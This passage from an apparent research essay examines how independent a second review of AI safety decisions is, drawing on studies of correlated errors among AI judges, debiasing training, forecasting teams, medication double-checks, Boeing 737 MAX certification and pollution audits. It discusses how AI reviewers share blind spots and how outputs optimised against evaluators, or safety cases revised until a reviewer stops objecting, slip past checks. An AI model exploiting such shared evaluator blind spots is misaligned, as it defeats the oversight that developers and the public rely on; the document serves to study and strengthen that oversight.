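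Judges can also grow more alike over time. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, where testing makes each version of a program more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Similarly, if a developer and its reviewer learned from the same published incidents and adopted the same improved tests, both could make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of the remaining ones in common.

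### AI systems as reviewers

AI models are cheap and fast reviewers, and developers already use them, as Anthropic did when it had Claude review its risk report. Studies since 2025 suggest that using another company's model adds less independence to such a review than one would expect.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. They also had models grade each other, and found that each grader overrated models weaker than itself because it marked their wrong answers as correct wherever it would have made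 the same mistake.

The 60% measures how often two wrong answers match, whereas the overlap rate, *d*, measures how often the second judge errs when the first has erred. In a yes-or-no decision about an unsafe model, two wrong answers always match, because both judges have approved it. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) provides figures for estimating *d*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and their answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The models were wrong about 32% of the time on average, and the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For two judges with the same error rate, *d* is that rate plus the correlation times the rate of correct answers, which here is 0.32 + 0.39 × 0.68, or about 59%. This is THERP's formula with the correlation as the weight on certain failure, so a typical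 pair of these models falls between moderate and high dependence.

Kohli calculates that the nine models together were worth about two independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, and on two further datasets the best member beat the panel. Differences in difficulty, measured by how much people disagreed about an item, explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. That doesn't rule out Eckhardt and Lee's explanation, because the items that are hard for language models may not be the ones that people disagree about. The human annotators' errors were less correlated than the models', but the comparison is biased in their favour because the answer key was their own majority view.

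*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) comes closest to measuring false approval. It measured how often two models accept the same false claim, using 15 models whose weights are public. The researchers read each model's verdict from its text output and also from its internal activity, using simple trained classifiers called probes. With probes, the second model exposed only 39% to 43% of the more accurate model's mistakes, depending on the type of probe, so *d* was about 57% to 61%. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors but barely changed the share of false claims that both accepted, which fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of probe and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the other. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a developer would learn much more by testing a particular pair than by checking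 who made the two models.

Stronger models' errors seem to overlap more, at least by Kim and colleagues' measure. Kim's team reports that concurrent work by Goel and colleagues also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different kind of AI judge. It found that the two kinds erred in the same places, and still did when the researchers switched to each vendor's higher-tier model.

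Overlap can rise while shared mistakes become less common. In the easy-and-hard example, if both judges improve to missing 1% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, *d* rises from 50% to 72%, but the share of unsafe cases that pass both falls from 9% to 6.4%. Gorbett and colleagues found a similar effect when they used probes to read the models' internal activity instead of their text. The share of false claims that both models accepted fell from about 13% to 9%, almost entirely because the probes were more accurate. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text outputs.

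A much stronger AI reviewer can therefore be a good check even if it is similar to the internal judge, because the two cannot share more misses than the reviewer makes. If the internal judge misses 20% of unsafe cases and the reviewer misses only 2%, *d* is at most 10%. But if the internal judge improves until it also misses only 2%, *d* could be as high as 100%.

Adding more models is a poor substitute for independent checks. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same 17 of 330 maths problems. That is 5.2%, more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. A developer that measured *d* for each pair of reviewers would therefore underestimate how often the whole panel fails together, for example by approving an unsafe plan, which no voting rule could then stop.

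These studies mostly used exam questions, short claims and other items with known answers, so their figures may not apply to the review of a safety case, where the overlap could well be higher. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) recommends measuring shared errors on the outputs a system produces when optimised to score well with its evaluators, because those are the outputs the evaluators will have to judge. The same reasoning applies when a developer revises a safety case until an AI reviewer stops objecting. Each revision fixes problems the reviewer can detect and leaves the ones it can't, so the final approval is weaker evidence than approval of a first draft.

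Developers can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models about each claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models accept both statements, they certainly share a mistake. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, this method caught between 30% and 78% of the false claims that both models' text outputs accepted, depending on the dataset. It misses every case where both models are consistently wrong, and a reviewer who shares the developer's mistaken belief will usually be consistent about it.

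## How much does each remedy achieve in experiments?

Psychologists have tested both remedies, mostly on tasks where the right answer is known or soon will be. About an hour of training improves people's judgements somewhat, and the benefit can last for months. Adding other people's judgements has often helped more. Few studies allow a direct comparison, and none involved decisions about AI models.

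### Training people to avoid bias

Early attempts to train people out of biased thinking had little success beyond the kinds of problem used in the training. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) tested whether a single session could do better. They ran two experiments, each completed by about 240 people in Pittsburgh, who were randomly assigned to watch a 30-minute video or play a computer game for about an hour. Each video and game explained three biases and how to counter them. Players of the game also made decisions, received feedback on how biased they had been and were given practice problems. The first experiment covered three biases including confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The second covered three others, including anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information one considers.

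Participants took tests of bias before the session, straight after it and again 8 or 12 weeks later.

| | Bias reduction straight after | Bias reduction at follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% | 35% (8 weeks) |
| Video, first experiment | 19% | 20% (8 weeks) |
| Game, second experiment | 32% | 24% (12 weeks) |
| Video, second experiment | 26% | 19% (12 weeks) |

The video was better at teaching people to recognise biases. Straight after the first experiment, viewers scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognising biases, and players scored 59. But the players' own answers were less biased, so a developer that trains its decision-makers should probably give them practice and feedback as well as a lecture. The first game also reduced forms of confirmation bias that it had not taught.

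Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. Nearly 30% of the people recruited did not complete the follow-up.

A lower score on a bias test does not guarantee better decisions. Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, gave the first experiment's game to graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school. In an ordinary class, the students also worked on a case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. They had to decide whether a racing team should race despite the risk of engine failure. The possible winnings are a reason to race, but the data show that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold. To see this, students had to compare two charts with different scales, one of races with engine failures and one of races without.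 Nobody told them that the game and the case were connected.

Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. This is a relative reduction of 19%, as the journal's abstract now states, though it originally gave 29%. The effect seemed to last. Among students who had trained up to 11 days earlier, 57% chose to race, compared with 63% of those who had trained 43 to 52 days earlier, a difference that could be due to chance.

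The students chose their own training sessions, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. For example, the trained students did better on a short test of reflective thinking, though the game itself may have caused that. The effect remained when Sellier and colleagues adjusted for these scores and for grades. It also remained among students who played the game within three days before or after the case. In that group, 48% of the trained students and 73% of the untrained students chose to race.

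Racing was a false approval here, so the figures also show what a second judge could have achieved. If two untrained students decided separately and the team raced only when both chose to, it would race 52% of the time (0.722²). Adding a second untrained student with a veto therefore prevents more false approvals than training the first, even though the case is hard enough that the overlap rate between untrained students is 72%. With two trained students, the team would race 35% of the time.

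Racing was never the right choice in the case the students were given, so the study could not measure how often training led them to wrongly reject it. The trained students were less confident in their decisions, and some may just have become more cautious. But their written reasons relied less on evidence that favoured racing, which suggests that caution was not the only effect of the training. Most of the trained students still chose to race.

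### Giving the judge an AI assistant

A developer can also try to improve its decision-makers' judgement by giving them an AI system to consult. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2025) had 991 people forecast six quantities or events with the help of a language model. People who had either of two stronger assistants were 24% to 28% more accurate than people who had a weaker model that gave no forecasts. One of the stronger assistants was instructed to reason like an expert forecaster. The other also helped, although it was instructed to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened in the past. Today's models are much more capable, so the gain may now be larger.

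Bad advice from an assistant can also make people's judgements worse. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six cases to diagnose, with suggestions from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the other doctors. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training in using AI and were free to ignore the chatbot.

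People may also lose skill by relying on a tool that works. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish clinics that introduced AI that highlights possible growths. Afterwards, doctors working without the AI found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4%. The study was observational, so something else may have changed over the same months, but the drop is large enough to take seriously.

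If a developer's executives and its outside reviewer consult the same AI model about a safety decision, an error in its advice can mislead both. Each may be more accurate than before, but a larger share of their errors may be ones they both make.

### Training, teams and pooled forecasts

The best evidence on both remedies comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as Serbia becoming an official candidate for EU membership by the end of 2011. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, ran experiments on its own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports results from the first two years, which covered 199 questions.

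In the first year, the project randomly assigned people to different kinds of training or none, and to work alone or in teams. The more effective training took about 45 minutes and taught people to ask how often similar events had happened before, to average estimates from several sources, and to watch for errors such as overconfidence. Team members could exchange news, forecasts and criticism on a shared website. In the second year, the project kept the more effective training and the teams. Some people in that year's untrained group had received a different kind of training in the first year, so the second-year results probably understate the training's effect.

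The project measured accuracy by the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and what happened, added up over the possible outcomes. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible score. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not, so the score heavily penalises confident mistakes. These are the average scores for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question's life:

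| Forecasters | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| Alone, with training | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| In a team, no training | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| In a team, with training | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Training alone reduced the score by 10% in the first year and 8% in the second. Teamwork alone reduced it by about 18% in both years, and the two together reduced it by 25% in the first year and 28% in the second. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) puts the gains from training and collaborative work at roughly 10% each. Its collaborative category also includes prediction markets, where people trade on what they expect to happen.

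In these middle weeks, the combined gain from training and teamwork was roughly the sum of their separate gains. Across the whole second year, however, Mellers and colleagues found that untrained people working alone did much worse than everyone else, which suggests that the two remedies partly corrected the same mistakes. Training also did not help teams in the last week of a question that year, when trained and untrained teams both scored 0.16.

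Team members influence each other before they give their forecasts, so a team is not quite the same as a second judge. They also received extra training in how to criticise each other usefully. In the first year, another group worked alone but could see the spread of other people's forecasts. In the middle weeks, untrained members of this group scored 0.39, hardly better than the 0.40 of people who couldn't see others' forecasts, while untrained teams scored 0.33. Over the whole year, seeing the forecasts did help, but less than being in a team. A developer may therefore learn more from a reviewer who explains an objection than from one who only gives a verdict.

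Pooling is closer to adding independent judges, because people can forecast separately before someone combines their answers. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) compared ways of pooling forecasts from the tournament. For untrained people working alone, a simple average of their forecasts had a Brier score about 0.05 lower than their individual forecasts did, on a scale from 0 (best) to 1. In a related analysis of the same tournament, such people scored about 0.21 on average, so pooling removed roughly a quarter of their error. Five forecasters were enough for most of the gain, and adding up to 70 more improved the average only slightly.

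Better methods of pooling forecasts achieved more. The project's best methods gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and moved the combined probability closer to 0 or 1. Tetlock and colleagues estimate that these methods were 35% more accurate than a simple average. A developer can't copy the weighting by past record because it lacks the track records.

Unlike a veto, pooling estimates can also correct excessive caution. If an internal team puts the chance of serious harm at 8% and a reviewer puts it at 2%, averaging lowers the developer's estimate to 5%. The tournament results are therefore better evidence for asking reviewers to estimate risks than for giving them a veto.

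### Less bias, more information or less noise?

The accuracy gains do not show which kind of error each remedy removed. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a statistical model to find out. It illustrates the model's three parts with a forecaster who must give the probability of two heads in two tosses of a fair coin.

Someone who knows nothing about the results of two fair coin tosses should put the chance that both landed heads at 25%. Someone who has seen the first toss should say 50% if it was heads and 0% if it was tails. These forecasts vary with the outcome, so the variation reflects information. A forecaster who wrongly believes that the coin lands heads 60% of the time would say 36% before seeing any toss, which is bias. Another forecaster might mistake an unrelated toss for the first one and say 50% or 0% based on that. Those forecasts would be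 right on average, but their variation would be noise because it is unrelated to the outcome.

For real events, the model assumes that an event happens if a hidden quantity, *Z\**, is above zero. *Z\** stands for the sum of everything that bears on the event. Each forecaster acts on an imperfect reading of it, *Z*. The three parts are then:

- bias = average of *Z* − average of *Z\**
- information = covariance of *Z* and *Z\**
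- noise = variance of *Z* − covariance of *Z* and *Z\**

The covariance measures how closely the forecaster's reading follows the truth, and noise is the remaining variation. The effect of changing one part depends on the other two, so Satopää and colleagues averaged each part's contribution over the six possible orders of changing them. They applied the model to forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known. The table shows how much each part reduced the Brier score, as a share of the comparison group's score.

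| Change | Less bias | More information | Less noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training people who work alone | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% | 7.0% |
| Training people who work in teams | 0.9% | 1.3% | 10.0% | 12.2% |
| Putting untrained people in teams | 3.7% | 2.0% | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Putting trained people in teams | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% | 17.9% |

The project designed the training to reduce bias, but the training helped almost entirely by reducing noise. One likely reason is that people who base their first estimate on how often similar events have happened will start from similar numbers. Teamwork, too, worked mainly by reducing noise, but unlike the training it also clearly reduced bias. The project had warned teams about groupthink and told them to question each other's arguments, so an ordinary committee may not do as well.

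Training did not make teamwork less useful in this analysis. Teamwork reduced the error of trained people by 17.9% and of untrained people by 14.0%, though the two comparisons used different sets of questions. This suggests that a developer with well-trained staff still needs other people's judgement.

Simple averaging did not remove bias. Satopää and colleagues found that averaging untrained people's probabilities improved their score by 0.07 by reducing noise, but 0.02 of this gain was lost because averaging also added bias and discarded some information. Most groups in the tournament overestimated the chance that things would change, and averaging does not remove an error that the forecasts share. Averaging also had less noise to remove when the forecasters had worked in a team.

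The same should hold for a developer's reviewers. If better training and discussion have already made its staff consistent, adding another reviewer with similar views would reduce noise only a little.

The model's figures for noise include overconfidence and underconfidence as well as random carelessness, and they may also include systematic errors that the model does not represent. For instance, people might trust one kind of evidence too much, which could make them too optimistic on some questions and too pessimistic on others. Over many questions these errors would look like noise, but a second person who trusted that evidence as much would repeat them.

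### Asking the same person twice

A developer might hope to get some of the benefit of a second judge by asking its own decision-makers to think again. Vul and Pashler (2008) tested this idea in *Measuring the Crowd Within*. They asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States, and then asked for a second guess without warning them beforehand. Some guessed again immediately and others three weeks later.

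The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. The gain was about a tenth as large as the gain from averaging with another person's guess when the second guess was immediate, and about a third as large when it came three weeks later. This fits Swain and Guttmann's observation that people who wait a day before redoing their own arithmetic are less likely to repeat a mistake.

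The difference depends on how closely the errors match. If two guesses are equally accurate on average, averaging them reduces the mean squared error by a fraction (1 − *ρ*)/2, where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If *ρ* is 0.4 for two different people, averaging their guesses removes 30% of the error. A gain one-third as large (10%) from the same person guessing again three weeks later would then imply a *ρ* of 0.8, and a gain one-tenth as large (3%) from an immediate second guess would imply 0.94.

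A developer could easily reconsider a decision after a break before a release. But the break only helps people forget how they reached their first answer. They still have the same knowledge and interests, so reconsidering is a poor substitute for outside review.

### One radiologist or two?

Breast cancer screening provides a large test of whether a better first judge can replace a routine second one. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared this with AI-supported reading. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026.

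In the AI group, software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so most women in this group had one human reader instead of two. In interim results, radiologists' reading workload was 44% lower, or slightly more than one reading per examination.

Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers diagnosed either at that screening or before the next one, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and there were no more false alarms. The share that screening missed fell from 26.2% to 19.5%, or by about a quarter. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some of the additional cancers found at screening might never have caused symptoms, in which case the improvement in detection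 overstates the benefit to patients.

The result shows that assigning a second human reader to every case is not always the best use of that reader. It does not show that one good judge is enough, because the software examined every mammogram and was in effect a second judge, with errors that differed from a radiologist's. The trial also gave radiologists the software and removed most second readings at the same time. No group had two radiologists with AI for every examination, so the trial could not establish how many more cancers that would have found.

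A developer could copy this arrangement by sending only its riskiest decisions to outside review, but the results would depend heavily on how it chose them. In the trial, the score came from software trained on many earlier mammograms with known outcomes. A developer has no such score, and if its own staff decide which models look risky enough for review, nobody else will check the models they wrongly believe to be safe.

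### How far the results apply to safety decisions

All these tasks gave researchers many cases with known answers, whereas a developer makes few major safety decisions and may never learn whether they were right. Without known answers, it is harder for people to learn and harder to tell whether they have learned. Morewedge and colleagues note that expertise in a field seems to depend on clear feedback and on how often the outcome occurs. The tournament's forecasters saw their Brier scores and could update their forecasts as often as they liked.

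Checking whether training has worked would take more cases than any developer has. Suppose training halves the share of unsafe models that an internal team approves, from 20% to 10%. The developer would need to observe about 200 decisions on unsafe models before the training and another 200 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual level of statistical significance. The developer could use invented cases instead, as the Paris study did, but it would then learn only how well its staff handle cases that somebody already knows how to construct.

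Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) points out that it is easier to tell whether someone has built a powerful technology than whether they correctly predicted that releasing it would cause an irreversible catastrophe. A developer's staff may therefore improve much faster at building models than at judging the danger.

Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on rare events. One tournament question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill at least one civilian by the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20% and lowered their estimates over time. On 11 December, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 of untrained people working alone. This one result does not show that the training was harmful,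 since events given a low probability sometimes happen. But a better average score is weak reassurance when a single false approval could do more harm than all the others together.

The forecasters also had little reason to prefer one answer to another, because the project paid them a fixed amount regardless of accuracy and most had no stake in whether Serbia became an EU candidate. An executive who wants to launch a model has a stake in the safety decision. The experiments offer little evidence that training reduces the bias such a stake creates, and in the tournament training barely reduced bias at all.

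Competition can distort judgement even when people want to be accurate. About ten days before questions closed, the tournament's top forecasters became slightly more biased than ordinary trained teams because they pushed their probabilities too close to zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the top forecasters were trying to finish first, since an extreme forecast usually earns a slightly better score and only occasionally a very bad one. A safety team that gets credit for every smooth launch could likewise push its risk estimates too close to zero.

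The evidence for second judges has limits too. The researchers pooled forecasts from people who had no relationship to protect, unlike an auditor who depends on a client. They also combined the forecasts by formula, so nobody could ignore an unwelcome forecast the way a developer can ignore an unwelcome opinion in an advisory review.

Developers could create some of the missing feedback by having staff forecast results they will soon learn. Before each release, staff could estimate how a model will score on a test they have not yet run, or how long outside testers will need to get past its safeguards. Within a year this would give a useful record of who is overconfident. But Morewedge and colleagues cite research showing that weather forecasters, who judge the chance of rain very well, are overconfident when answering general knowledge questions. Someone who predicts test scores well may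 likewise be no better than their colleagues at judging whether the tests measure the right thing.

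## When have outside checks worked or failed in other industries?

Unlike the forecasters in the tournament, most people who check others' work have a client to please or a colleague they might offend. Pollution audits in India, double-checks of medicines, the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX and the review of financial models in banks show how much these pressures matter. The evidence ranges from a large randomised trial to a regulator's definition of good practice, so the cases do not deserve equal weight.

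### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to have an outside auditor visit three times a year, measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. On paper the rules were strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees, had to renew their certification every two years and could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row. Auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification.

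*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the third-party audit system was largely corrupt. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits, and an audit often cost less than taking the measurements would have, which suggests that auditors skipped some of them. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a harmful air pollutant, but the paper found that 59% did. Auditors must therefore have passed at least 88% of the factories that broke this limit.

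The researchers and the regulator ran a two-year experiment with all 473 factories in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit. For a random half, they changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the work.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random 20% of readings without warning.
- In the second year, they tied auditors' pay to how accurate these repeat visits showed them to be.

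Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the change in incentives, not from hiring more honest people. Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The dirtiest factories, which risked the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

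Because the four changes were tested together, the trial cannot show how much each contributed, though Duflo and colleagues give non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. They also cite supporting research on credit ratings, which compared an agency paid by the companies it rates with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

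Reviewers face a similar temptation when an AI developer picks and pays them. Gujarat's remedy would be harder to copy, because nobody can directly measure a model's safety the way engineers can remeasure a chimney's emissions within weeks. The nearest equivalent would be for a separate team to rerun a random sample of a reviewer's tests.

### Double-checks of medicines

Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain drugs before a patient receives them. Neither nurse gains from letting an error through, but the second nurse's check is only weakly independent of the first's.

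*Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) describes a study in which observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The hospital's rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses, and the nurses almost always did one. But only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, as when one nurse reads out a calculated dose and the other agrees with it.

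These mandatory checks had no clear benefit. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a double-check, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. Only 231 of the doses lacked a complete check, so the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. When checks were optional, nurses chose to do one for 416 of 1,577 doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses who ask for an optional check may be more careful or less busy, or they may be unsure of something and want a real answer. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours of work per thousand doses.

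Because so few of the checks were independent, the study provides a lot of evidence about double-checking as hospitals practise it, but almost none about how well independent checks would work. Other research does not answer that question either. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review, found only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant difference and one measured only whether nurses followed the rules.

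The study that found no significant difference was a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, in which researchers planted a wrong drug and a wrong dose. When the rules required a double-check, every pair caught the wrong drug, compared with 54% when one nurse checked alone. But only 33% of the pairs caught the wrong dose, compared with 9% for single checks. The two groups handled different drugs, which may explain part of the gap.

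An older trial allows a rough estimate of how often a second checker misses the first one's errors. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* reports that nurses in the trial made 2.12 errors per thousand doses with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. If the first nurse was equally careful in both cases, the second nurse missed about 71% of the first one's errors. On the nuclear handbook's scale, that falls between high and complete dependence.

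Hospitals also struggle to get the checks done. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report in *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking* that the share of doses nurses checked as required ranged from half to nearly all in observational studies. Interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague prevented some checks, and some nurses skipped the check when they trusted their own and their colleagues' accuracy. Junior nurses may also hesitate to question a senior nurse's work. Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring the check only in riskier situations and giving nurses the time and staff to check independently. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices also defended judicious use of independent double-checks in a reply to the 2019 review.

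A reviewer who begins with a developer's risk report is much like a nurse who hears the dose before calculating it. The developer could instead give the reviewer the test results first, ask for a written estimate of the risk, and only then share its own argument. This would take little extra effort, and any difference between the two estimates would show where to look more closely.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

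Many critics of AI developers want an outside regulator with a legal veto, and aircraft certification has one. In the United States, a manufacturer cannot sell a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor set off MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

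The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's staff. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), about 1,500 Boeing employees acted as the FAA's representatives, and an FAA office of about 45 people, 24 of them engineers, oversaw them. Boeing paid and supervised the representatives. The FAA at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself, but later delegated that to Boeing too.

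Some of the representatives knew of concerns about MCAS that the FAA did not know about. In a simulator, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react faster. Several representatives knew about the test, but none told the FAA, because no rule required it. In 2016 a representative asked what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing looked into it, concluded that the design broke no requirement, and made minor adjustments, but the FAA never heard about the question.

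The representatives had reasons to stay quiet. In an internal Boeing survey from 2016, 39% of respondents perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Under an earlier system, company engineers who worked on the FAA's behalf dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. The newer system put Boeing managers between the engineers and the agency, partly to reduce the number of questions reaching the FAA's experts.

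The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and they were guessing when they said FAA engineers would probably have spotted the danger if they had known all the details. But the Department of Transportation's inspector general, who audits the FAA, supports the central finding. The FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that its representatives were adequately independent. The inspector general also found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Following that process therefore did not ensure that anyone outside Boeing understood the most dangerous part of the design.

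Delegating checks to company engineers can work. The FAA relied on them for years while maintaining what the inspector general calls an excellent safety record, and they know the aircraft better than an official could. The weakness at Boeing was that the officials with the veto depended on the company's employees for information.

Running its own tests does not fully protect a regulator either. Before the FAA let the aircraft fly again, it tested how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. An investigation by the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing inappropriately influenced those tests.

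The FAA has since returned some responsibility to Boeing. *FAA will allow Boeing to resume certifying its planes are airworthy* (Funk, 2026) reported in July that the company could again make the final safety checks on all its new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. These checks cover individual planes as they leave the factory, not the design. For months, Boeing and FAA inspectors had done the checks in alternate weeks, and the agency said their findings were similar.

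That evidence is useful, but it cannot show the overlap rate. The inspectors took turns, so only one group inspected each plane, and nobody learned whether the FAA would have caught what Boeing missed. Similar findings could also mean that both groups overlook the same defects. To measure the overlap, both would have to inspect the same planes without seeing each other's results. Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026) reported that in November the inspector general began a new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers.

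### Effective challenge in banks

Banks use quantitative models to set prices, estimate losses on loans and decide how much capital to hold. In 2011, American bank supervisors issued guidance asking for "effective challenge" of these models, meaning critical review by people who can get a model changed. They wrote that this depends on incentives, competence and influence.

The supervisors replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026). The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the idea in slightly different words. Under it, reviewers should have the expertise to criticise a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing and influence in the organisation to bring about changes. Banks should normally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent business need makes this impossible,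 they should pay closer attention to the model's limitations and consider restricting its use until validation is complete.

The revised guidance is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI, which the supervisors consider too new and fast-changing to cover, so it is only an analogy for AI developers.

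The supervisors' list explains much of what went wrong elsewhere. Gujarat's auditors could measure pollution but had an incentive not to. The Boeing representative who asked about repeated activation was competent enough to see the problem but lacked the influence to bring it to the FAA. The list omits access to evidence, perhaps because a bank's reviewers work inside the bank and can usually get it. The FAA had engineers and a veto, but neither helped while it lacked Boeing's test results.

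The guidance comes with no outcome data, so it does not show that banks with effective challenge make fewer mistakes. It reflects what supervisors and banks believe they have learned from experience, which makes it weaker evidence than the Gujarat trial.

Engineers who work on self-driving cars define independence similarly. In *Independence and Safety*, Koopman calls a safety review independent if the reviewers are technically competent and have no substantial incentive to reach a particular conclusion. An assessor whose stock options will be worthless if the launch is late fails this test, even if no manager applies pressure. An outside team that helped the company prepare for the assessment also fails.

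Koopman sees an advantage in requiring a favourable assessment before release. Managers then have to satisfy the assessor to meet a deadline, so the pressure that might have led them to cut corners gives them a reason to make the product safe. But Gujarat's factories also needed audits, and they bought favourable ones. Requiring approval therefore works much better when the company cannot choose or dismiss the person who gives it.

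### How a check can make things worse

The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that safeguards can reduce safety. His 2004 paper, *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, describes three ways posting more guards might fail to make a nuclear site more secure.

Extra safeguards can add new ways for the whole system to fail. For example, a guard might help a thief. If each guard independently has a 1% chance of being corrupt, and one corrupt guard is enough for a theft, going from one guard to five raises the risk from insiders from 1% to 4.9%. Similarly, each outside reviewer with deep access to a developer's systems gives attackers another person to bribe or hack.

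People may also shirk when they know that others are responsible for the same task. Two guards who hear a noise may each leave it to the other to investigate. Finally, people who feel better protected may take greater risks. Before the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, managers at the company that made its booster rockets reasoned that if the cold kept one rubber seal in a joint from closing, a second seal behind it would close the gap. But the cold stiffened both seals, so the managers were relying on a backup that did not make the launch safer.

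Sagan shows that safeguards can backfire, but not that they usually do. It is hard to say how often people become less careful because someone else will check their work. Zhao and colleagues warn that double-checking may shift responsibility between two nurses and reduce each one's attention, especially when their roles are unclear. This is plausible, but the evidence comes largely from interviews and nurses' own accounts of their work. The hospital studies count the errors that remain after both nurses have finished, so they cannot show whether the first nurse made more errors when expecting a check.

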